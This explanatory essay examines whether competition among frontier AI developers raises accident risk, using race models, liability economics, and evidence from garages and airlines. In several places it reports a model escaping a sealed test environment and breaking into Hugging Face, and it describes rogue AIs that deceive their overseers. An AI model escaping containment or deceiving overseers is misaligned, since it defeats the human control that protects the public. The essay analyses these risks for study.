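# Commercial Incentives and the Risk of AI Accidents

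## The claim and the terms it rests on

A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that competition between the companies building it will end in a disaster that none of them wanted. The companies in question are the frontier developers, those that build the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, as Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both were preparing to list on the stock market while competing hard with each other and trying to outpace Chinese developers. Economists, AI researchers and former employees put the argument in different ways, but its steps usually come in the same order:

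1. Whoever reaches a new level of capability first collects a large reward, so speed is worth a great deal.
2. If something goes wrong, part of the loss falls on people outside the company, which therefore has less reason to be careful than the public would like.
3. Staff, outside researchers or the company's own tests give warning of a danger, and managers under pressure discount it.
4. The company releases a powerful system, or runs tests on one, before it knows how to control it.
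5. Harm follows that neither the company nor its users wanted.

No step guarantees the next. A company chasing a huge prize may still take care if it would have to pay for all the damage, and one that dismisses warnings may avoid an accident by luck. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it (an invented figure), the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding. But developers go through the sequence again with every new model, and the argument needs all five steps to hold only once.

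Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made a short version of this claim in an August 2026 Project Syndicate column, *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*. He writes that the United States and China are in an arms race that neither will slow, and that safety becomes secondary as speed becomes the priority. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He compares it with the unproven theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and attributes both to "human error and hubris—not malice".

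Rogoff applies that phrase only to those two events, not to AI disasters in general. In the same column he warns that rogue states and terrorist groups will try to use freely available models to make biological weapons, and he suggests that the most immediate danger may be political, from deepfakes, voter manipulation, and governments that use disorder as a reason to extend their powers. He says little about the middle of the chain, where the questions are who bears the losses and what happens to warnings inside a company. The racers he describes are mostly countries. He brings in companies when he reports their argument that regulation would make America lose ground to China. Rogoff replies that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs, so the race would never end. If he is right about the copying, the prize in the first step is smaller than the racers think, though they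 may well race for it anyway.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The terms for these dangers come largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), written when most analysts divided AI risk into misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with faked video made to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. The intention behind the harm matters most for the argument about incentives, so misuse here means harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, and accident means harm that neither the system's developer nor its user intended.

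Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the terms "accident" and "misuse" focus attention on the last step before the harm. People who think in these terms look for a malicious person to deter or lock out, or for an engineer who should have been more patient or competent. Both approaches assume that one agent could have made the danger much smaller by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the danger would stay about the same, because the same pressures would act on whoever took that agent's place. They call this third kind of danger structural. Similarly, it may be more useful to ask how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche than to ask what set the avalanche off. One of their examples is the First World War. On a prominent but disputed reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, even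 though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Their best example, which is also closer to the subject, is the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that a brake that triggered too readily would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Anyone who treated the death purely as a technical accident would have tried to improve the vision system, even though it had detected the pedestrian in time.

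The example supports a slightly weaker claim than the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe make. A single decision to leave the brake on would have saved that life, so the behavior of particular people did matter. The structural view adds a reason to expect that another team under the same pressures would also cut corners somewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe effects in two directions. AI can change the incentives people face, for instance by making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, and existing incentives can change how people build AI. The argument about commercial competition depends only on the second effect.

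*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, makes a finer division into four categories, each with a different kind of cause, given here in parentheses. Malicious use (intentional) covers people who set out to cause devastation, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The AI race (environmental or structural) covers competitive pressure that drives companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems, although this serves nobody's interest. Organizational risks (accidental) are accidents that grow out of the complexity of AI and of the institutions that build it, including leaks, neglected safety research and suppressed internal concerns. Rogue AIs (internal) are systems that their makers cannot control, perhaps because the systems pursue a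 badly specified goal to an extreme or deceive the people overseeing them.

Harm that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call an accident can fall under either organizational failure or rogue AI, depending on whether the failure lay mainly in the organization or in the aims the model had acquired. When a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, the problem is usually called misalignment. The five-step chain runs through three of the four categories, since a race creates the pressure, an organization fails to act on a warning, and a misaligned model may then do the damage. One disaster could therefore belong to all three categories, and it makes little sense to ask which of them "really" caused it.

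Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that organizations can have disasters even when they are not in a race. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which had no commercial rivals or customers. The leak followed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and it killed at least 66 people.

### Three degrees of blunder

In this argument, a blunder is an outcome that none of the decision-makers wanted. People can blunder whether they understand a lot or a little about what they are doing.

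An AI accident can result from a mistake that nobody notices, without any greed involved. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful and uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of its reward while cleaning up code. Training then rewarded what it should have discouraged, and overnight, with nobody stopping it, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

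In other cases the people in charge have a warning and set it aside. Uber's engineers knew the danger that an emergency brake guards against, but they gave more weight to the danger of looking worse than the competition.

Some people go ahead even though they know the risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. He called this "a hubristic gamble". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work in alignment science (research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. In the reply, which Smith reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Hubinger put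 the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and it describes the whole situation rather than Anthropic's own bet. Judging the bet requires knowing how much Anthropic's participation raises or lowers the danger. The reasoning Coxon attributes to his former colleagues implies that they think Anthropic's participation lowers it.

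Hendrycks and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a sane person might accept such odds. Military leaders estimate that a new AI weapon has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that without it they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If building the weapon removes the risk of defeat, leaders who want to minimize expected loss will build it whenever they consider extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). People who see the war as a struggle for survival could easily weigh it that way. People in neutral countries, who would lose nothing from the defeat but would die in the extinction, have no say in how the leaders weigh the two outcomes.

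Critch and Russell (2023) make similar distinctions in *TASRA*, a classification of AI harms to whole societies. Their first category covers harm from technology for which no unified group is primarily accountable. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The next three categories depend on what the creators expected. If they expected no major impact, the harm was "bigger than expected". If they expected an impact but no substantial risk, it was "worse than expected". If they saw the risk and let it stand as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, the category is "willful indifference". The remaining categories cover harm that criminals or states intend.

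A mistake no one saw fits either of the two "expected" branches. A knowing gamble counts as willful indifference, which is a harsh name for the attitude of someone who fears the outcome and believes that stopping would make it more likely. An ignored warning is harder to classify because the category depends on what the creators expected, and a company has no single expectation if an engineer expected harm and a manager did not. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI, describes how this happens: sharing responsibility among several roles, teams and levels of management dilutes it until no one in particular is answerable for the result.

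Even Rogoff's example is hard to classify. He treats the Hugging Face break-in as human error, but Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had published a commentary a week or so earlier headlined *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). The two views are compatible, since a person can expect a breakout sooner or later without knowing which flaw will allow it. But it is hard to call a failure a mistake nobody foresaw when outsiders regard it as a matter of time.

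Much of the quarrel over the word "accident" comes from this uncertainty about what people knew. The AI researcher David Krueger complains in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and would trade some risk of catastrophe for a large personal gain. Several replies defend the word. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, and that "structural" sounds much more like nobody's fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for an AI killing everyone when the people who switched it on did not want that, because newcomers tend to assume they did. The defenders have the stronger case on usage. A government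 commission investigated the "accident" at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, and assigned plenty of blame. But Krueger is right that the word leaves open how much the developers knew.

The strength of the argument about incentives depends on the kind of blunder. Unseen mistakes support it least because they also happen in organizations with nothing to sell, although haste presumably leaves less time to catch them. The remedy for them is better testing. Ignored warnings support the argument better if competition made people stop listening, and then it matters who hears a warning and whether that person can halt the work. A company that knowingly takes a risk already has the information, so only a different payoff or an agreement among rivals would help. "Blunder" may also be the wrong word in that case, since the risk can be sensible for the company even if it is terrible for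 people who never agreed to it.

### Two claims joined by a "therefore"

The usual argument contains two claims. The first is that commercial incentives lead developers to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. The second is that accidents are therefore the main danger from AI, greater than any deliberate misuse.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A company in a hurry may release a model with weak safeguards that a terrorist then uses, in which case haste has led to misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues list theft by malicious actors among the things that can go wrong at a careless developer. They also imagine a research team so excited about a model with biological skills that it publishes the model for anyone to download and adapt. Rogoff firmly believes in the race but does not rank accident first. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, written in the weeks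 after Coxon's resignation, Franzen (2026) worries less about extinction than about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

The reverse is possible too. If AI systems are hard enough to control, accidents could be the main danger even if the only developer were patient and publicly funded. State laboratories also leak, as happened at Sverdlovsk. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. Testing the first claim requires finding out whether developers take more risk when competition is stronger. The second claim compares accidents with deliberate harm, so it needs some estimate of the likelihood and scale of each, and Hubinger's 10 percent has no matching figure for deliberate harm.

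The comparison also depends on what counts as an accident. In a reply to Krueger, Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI but fails to align it. He counted the result as an accident, reasoning that what the person wanted makes no difference if the AI will not do it. Classifying cases by his rule gives more accidents and fewer crimes than classifying them by motive.

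## How a prize for being first lowers spending on safety

The argument about commercial incentives starts with the size of the prize. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic would value the companies at several trillion dollars. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will be spent on scaling up AI over the next five years. If investors wanted a 10 percent annual return on $7 trillion (an assumed rate), they would need $700 billion in profit a year. According to Mills, frontier developers must outpace competitors to earn a profit on the investment. They must also keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes at lower cost.

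Companies have a reason to spend less on safety when doing so lets them go faster and the winner gets far more than the runner-up. Researchers call this kind of contest a race. In most of their models, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. A large prize does not make a company careless by itself, because a company worth several trillion dollars also has that much to lose. And if the second company to reach a new level of capability earned nearly as much as the first, neither would have much reason to hurry.

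### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

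A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by D (the original paper writes Δ). The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, where s is the leader's level. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

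s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can afford a safety level of D/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1.

In one example, the lead is D = 0.2, a fifth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and enmity is e = 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of s = 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the follower and staying behind only 0.1, so it would cut its precautions and the leader would have to respond. The cutting stops when the leader reaches s = 0.25. The follower would then have to go down to 0.05 to overtake, and its expected payoff is 0.05 whether it overtakes or stays behind. At this safety level, the winner's AI has a 75 percent chance of causing a disaster. If e is 0.2 instead, D/e equals 1 and the leader can take every precaution without losing its place.

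The model gives these chances of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Racing leaves both teams worse off. In the example with a 75 percent chance of disaster, the leader expects 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both had taken full precautions, the same leader would have won, and each team would have received four times as much, 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. Neither team can bring about that result alone, because a leader that raised its safety level would give the follower a chance to overtake it. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

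Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1, so the absolute size of the prize doesn't matter in their model, only how much less second place is worth. If a disaster would leave a company with nothing, its enmity, e, is the share of the winner's gain that it forgoes by coming second. A company that expects $3 trillion from winning and $2.4 trillion from coming second, to use invented figures, has an enmity of 0.2. If second place is worth only $600 billion, its enmity is 0.8. So a growing prize makes a race more dangerous if the extra money goes to the winner, but safer if most of it goes to everyone who finishes.

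The model also fits AI companies badly here. By Coxon's account, his former colleagues at Anthropic were racing for the sake of safety. A follower who cares only that the AI works, whoever builds it, has e = 0. In the model, such a follower never undercuts the leader on safety, because it can win only by being less safe. Racing to overtake the leader for the sake of safety makes sense only if a company thinks it would be more careful at the same pace, which may be true but is something every company can believe about itself.

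Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. With more teams, the best and second-best tend to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. When μ and e are both 1, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Doubling μ to 2, which makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting, lowers the two-team figure to 42 percent. The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another, and it is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

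### A prize that is near or far away

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its precautions once, for a single race. Real developers release product after product, earn money from each, and watch what their competitors do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Reaching the final prize, B, takes W rounds of development, and each round also brings a smaller benefit, b. A careful team pays a cost in each round and moves at a speed of 1, while a careless team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, v (written s in the paper, where it does not stand for safety). With some probability, p, a team that is careless throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

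Han and colleagues simulate 100 virtual developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some developers are always careful, and some are always careless. Others reciprocate, starting out careful and then doing whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Each round is worth 4, the final prize is worth 10,000, and careless developers move one and a half times as fast as careful ones.

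If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the ordinary benefit of 4 hardly matters. Careless developers take over the population, even when carelessness has a 60 percent chance of ruining them. Reciprocity does little to stop them because the prize outweighs anything a team can gain or lose during the race. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Developers then do better by protecting the ordinary benefit, so careful and reciprocating developers take over. In this longer race, reciprocators do better than unconditionally careful developers when careless teams are rarely caught, and worse when they are often caught.

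The payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) show how large a risk developers will run in the short race. Ignoring the small sums earned in each round, two careful teams that share a prize B after W rounds each earn B/(2W) per round. Two careless teams work v times as fast but have a probability p of losing their winnings, so each expects (1 − p)vB/(2W) per round. Both teams are better off being careful if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33 percent.

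But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the entire prize. Suppose a team thinks its opponent is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the team is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one. If it is careless and escapes disaster, it gets the whole prize or half of it, and gets it sooner. Being careful is then the better choice only if p, a careless team's chance of disaster, is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would all prefer a careful race but end up in a careless one. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and say that regulation would help there.

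When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, they conclude, regulation would do harm because everyone gains by reaching the prize sooner. They even find conditions in the long race under which developers ought to be encouraged to take more risk. These conclusions depend on the model measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the main version, a careless developer loses its own winnings in a disaster, and in a variant the racers share the damage. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. A developer might sensibly accept a 30 percent chance of losing its own money, but that is no reason for the public to accept the same chance of a disaster that harms them too.

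The result also depends on which developers compete with each other. In the original simulations, any developer could compete with any other. When Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers in networks where a few had many competitors and most had few, carelessness became much less common in both short and long races. A regular grid, where each developer had four neighbors, made almost no difference. A few large companies dominate AI, so the original model may overstate the danger somewhat. However, the network results describe how behavior spreads among 100 or more players, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that.

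Frontier developers are in both kinds of race. They compete to keep customers from month to month, which resembles the long race. But if they also believe that AGI is close and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, the short race better describes how they will behave. A change in their forecasts could then make them less careful, even if the technology and the market stayed the same.

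### Why companies might race at a loss

In both of these models, a team hopes to gain from the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a race between companies that would be better off if nobody reached AGI. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe once built but slows the company down.

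When the same total resources are divided among more companies, more of the total goes into speed. A version of the Armstrong model in which no team knows how capable anyone is helps explain why. A team's own precautions protect it only if it wins, which happens one time in ten with ten equal teams. But a small increase in speed improves its chance of winning by about the same amount however many rivals it has, so speed becomes the better use of resources as the field grows. With both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.1 when there are ten.

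Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company expects to gain from AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, each company expects AGI to leave it worse off but races anyway. Dziuda gives the reason in their university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026): "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

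An example with invented numbers shows why a company might still race. Ten equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, with a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 50. Each company has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 70 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe that would make the prize worthless, so its expected gain is 7. Its expected loss from catastrophe is 15, for a net expected loss of 8. If it drops out and the other nine continue at about the same risk, it still expects to lose 15 and has no chance of the prize. It therefore races, although it would be better off if nobody did. With only three companies and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each would expect a net gain of about 17 and would prefer the race to no race.

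*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model, which treats deploying AGI as an investment that a company can make now or postpone. It identifies a "suicide region" where companies deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose money. The prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter them in the way mutual destruction is supposed to deter nuclear powers. A nuclear power can hope to avoid war by holding back, but a company that holds back from AGI still faces the catastrophe if its rivals continue.

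The model offers one explanation for why executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while investing billions in it. In the model, these warnings could be sincere, though people often take them as marketing or hypocrisy. Requests for rules that bind the whole industry could be sincere too, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone might gain if every company had to slow down. The executives' behavior does not prove this explanation, since someone who did not believe the warnings could say and do the same things.

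In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it also makes AGI safer, because they have room to spend on safety as well as speed. When the number of companies is above the critical number, the same resources raise the chance of catastrophe. The $7 trillion that investors may put into AI could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how many companies are competing for the lead. Limits on computing power could make AGI less safe in a market with few competitors. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would be awkward for a government that worries about monopoly. It would also rest on a critical number that depends on how likely catastrophe is, and people disagree widely about that.

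### Car inspections and airlines

All of these results are deduced from assumptions. Nobody can yet compare the number of AGI disasters at companies with many rivals and companies with few, but in other industries economists have counted cases of businesses taking too little care.

One of the largest of these studies concerns car emissions tests in New York State. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They found that car owners were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and losing a customer can mean losing years of repair work. They then counted each garage's competitors within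 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

Each additional competitor raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for, such as the car's mileage, model and age. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, about one more car passes for every hundred that should fail. Garages became more lenient with each additional competitor, up to about the sixth.

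Crowded areas might differ from quiet ones for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues ran several checks. Some garages belong to organizations such as police departments and universities and test only the organization's own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and nearby garages did not make them more lenient. Among the other garages, the effect appeared in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer cars. Garages that had opened within the past year responded to nearby competitors much more strongly than established ones. Two in five new garages closed within a year, so they had good reason to be desperate for customers. Together, these results make the pattern hard to explain without competition.

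The study gives fairly good evidence that competition can make businesses less careful when customers want less care and the harm, in this case air pollution, falls on others. It does not show businesses racing for a single large prize. It also gives little information about the overall scale of the problem, which was already serious. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, some of them outside New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

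Airlines are a better comparison in one respect, because their accidents kill people. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared the finances and accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher were associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. This estimate is rather imprecise, but it becomes larger and more precise when each airline is compared only with its own record in other years. That is evidence against the explanation that good managers simply produce both profits and safe flights. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect.

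This result is about profit, so it supports a claim about racing only if competition reduces profit margins and airlines then spend less on safety. The American government provided a more direct test in 1978, when it deregulated the industry and let airlines compete on price. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the evidence, reports that accident rates kept falling roughly in line with the trend before 1978, though many people had expected more crashes. Average accidents per million flights were 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before it. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, which ought to have increased if airlines were neglecting maintenance, fell even more steeply.

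The main exception was among new airlines. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 1 in 870,000 on a group of 19 new airlines, against 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. This is limited evidence, because the new airlines' figure comes from only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, but it points in the same direction as the evidence from new garages in New York.

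Other research also finds no simple link between profit and safety. Early studies found no relationship, although Rose thinks they covered too few airlines and years to detect one. A later study by Madsen, described in BYU News, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were most likely to have accidents when their profits were close to target, and safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which results missed or beat the target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. If that is right, a company that can just reach its target by saving a little on safety may be more dangerous than one in serious financial trouble. A newly listed AI company with quarterly expectations to meet could be in this position, but that is a guess by analogy.

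Other evidence suggests that competition makes companies behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chen, Tian, Xu and Zhang, reports less misconduct at companies whose products were more threatened by rivals. Misconduct also fell after large tariff cuts suddenly exposed industries to foreign competition, which makes it less likely that well-behaved companies merely happened to be in competitive markets. Companies under more competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. The researchers think competition disciplines lax managers, partly because wrongdoers later lose business, but only when they face serious competitors.

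These findings can be reconciled. Competition gives customers more of what they want, so its effect on safety depends largely on whether customers want the safety in question and can tell if it is missing. Air passengers want to arrive alive, and an airline that crashes may lose them to another airline. Insurers and employees also have reason to watch an airline's safety, and federal safety inspectors continued their work after 1978. Car owners, by contrast, want their cars to pass emissions tests and hardly notice their own contribution to the smog.

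### What the models take for granted

All three groups of models assume that safety work slows developers down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Han and colleagues make careful developers slower, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have safety draw on the same pool of resources. This is sometimes clearly true. Testing an AI system for another month delays its release by a month, and Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off over their emergency brake. But a system that ignores instructions or makes things up is also a bad product, and fixing it is hard to classify as either safety or capability work.

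*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses this overlap to argue that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of AI accident, but not rare catastrophes. Preventing a rare catastrophe requires research into dangers that have not yet appeared, and a company competing for its place in the market has little time for that, even if the research would serve its long-term interests. The paper cites a growing number of reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

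That distinction fits the evidence from other industries. Customers will notice if an AI agent deletes their files, so a developer can attract them by preventing it. But they will not notice if the developer reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not customers. The race models therefore seem most relevant to the least visible precautions. They are a poor guide to everyday reliability, and the race could still be harmful even if AI products become more dependable every year.

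The other important assumption is that the winner takes most of the prize. This may not hold, because customers can move between developers, open-weight models offer a cheaper alternative, and rivals may copy a breakthrough, as Rogoff expects of China. Each of these makes second place more valuable and lowers e. However, competitors act on what they believe about the prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends assuming that they see victory in the race to AGI as deciding the fate of humanity, and Mills quotes a post by President Trump: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

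Companies could make the prize less lopsided by promising to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise, made by every company, to the Armstrong model. The winner then keeps less and everyone gets something from the donation, so companies have less reason to skimp on safety. How well this works depends on how much the companies value the causes. Suppose they value each dollar donated at 60 cents, whoever gives it. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a pledge of about 83 percent of the winnings would allow the leader to take full precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 percent to zero.

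The leader would also gain from the pledge. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.67, because it would be sure to collect a share of the prize instead of probably destroying all of it. The follower's expected payoff would rise from 0.05 to 0.53. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from such a pledge under a wide range of conditions, and that the gain tends to be greatest where the race is most dangerous. However, it is hard to get anyone to believe the promise, because a company that had won a race to AGI might be powerful enough to interfere with the courts meant to enforce it.

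## Who pays when a system causes harm

An AI accident can hurt customers, strangers and rival developers as well as the company that caused it. The Armstrong model includes only the losses of the racing teams. A real developer deciding how careful to be will consider the damages, fines and lost sales it might face, and the possible ruin of its business. Unless its managers are unusually public-spirited, it will give much less weight to harm that nobody can make it pay for.

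In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. Courts can make the developer bear some of this cost by awarding damages to victims, but they can't collect more than the developer has.

### A company can lose only what it owns

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, analyzes how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Lawyers call such people and companies judgment-proof. They take too little care because they can't be made to pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000, for example, loses $30,000 whether the damage comes to $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 gives that person no reason to be careful.

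Even a very rich company may reject a worthwhile precaution if the possible harm is greater than the company could pay for. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion to lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent (all figures are invented). On average, the precaution would save society 0.1 percent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice its cost. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so the precaution would save it only $1 billion. Its managers could therefore decline the precaution even if they judged the danger correctly. The company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the precaution to save it more than it cost.

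Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss from an accident, and y the company's assets, where y is less than L. Society is best off when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company that is liable for any harm it causes minimizes x + p(x)y instead, because it can lose no more than its assets. If its assets are a tenth of the possible loss, it rejects every precaution that prevents less than $10 of expected harm per dollar spent.

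The limit also affects whether a company takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, if the developer above expected to earn $30 billion from a new model, it would accept a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, which costs it $10 billion on average. Society's average loss would be $100 billion, and the model would have to bring other people large benefits to offset it.

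Economists have found an exception in which judgment-proof companies take too much care. If an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions effectively cost it a little less than their price. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this effect cannot lead to excessive care when precautions reduce only the size of an accident and not its likelihood. For rare disasters, the effect is small with either kind of precaution. In the example, it lowers the effective cost of the $5 billion precaution by about 1 percent.

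### A danger that rivals share

Even if AI could harm only the companies building it, they would still have reason to develop it too fast, because each company's research also endangers the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate this effect from competition for the prize.

Gan's model begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies each divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each company chooses how much goes to research on stronger models, and a larger share lets it finish sooner.

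In Gan's analysis, a catastrophe at any one of three labs destroys the value of all three. AI models become more dangerous as they become more capable, but safety knowledge grows every month and makes all later models less dangerous. Slower progress gives the labs more safety knowledge at each stage, but also exposes them to the danger for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more than the longer exposure, so delay reduces the danger.

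If no catastrophe happens, one of the three labs wins a commercial prize and all three keep the rest of their value. A lab that finishes a year before the other two has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if they all finish together.

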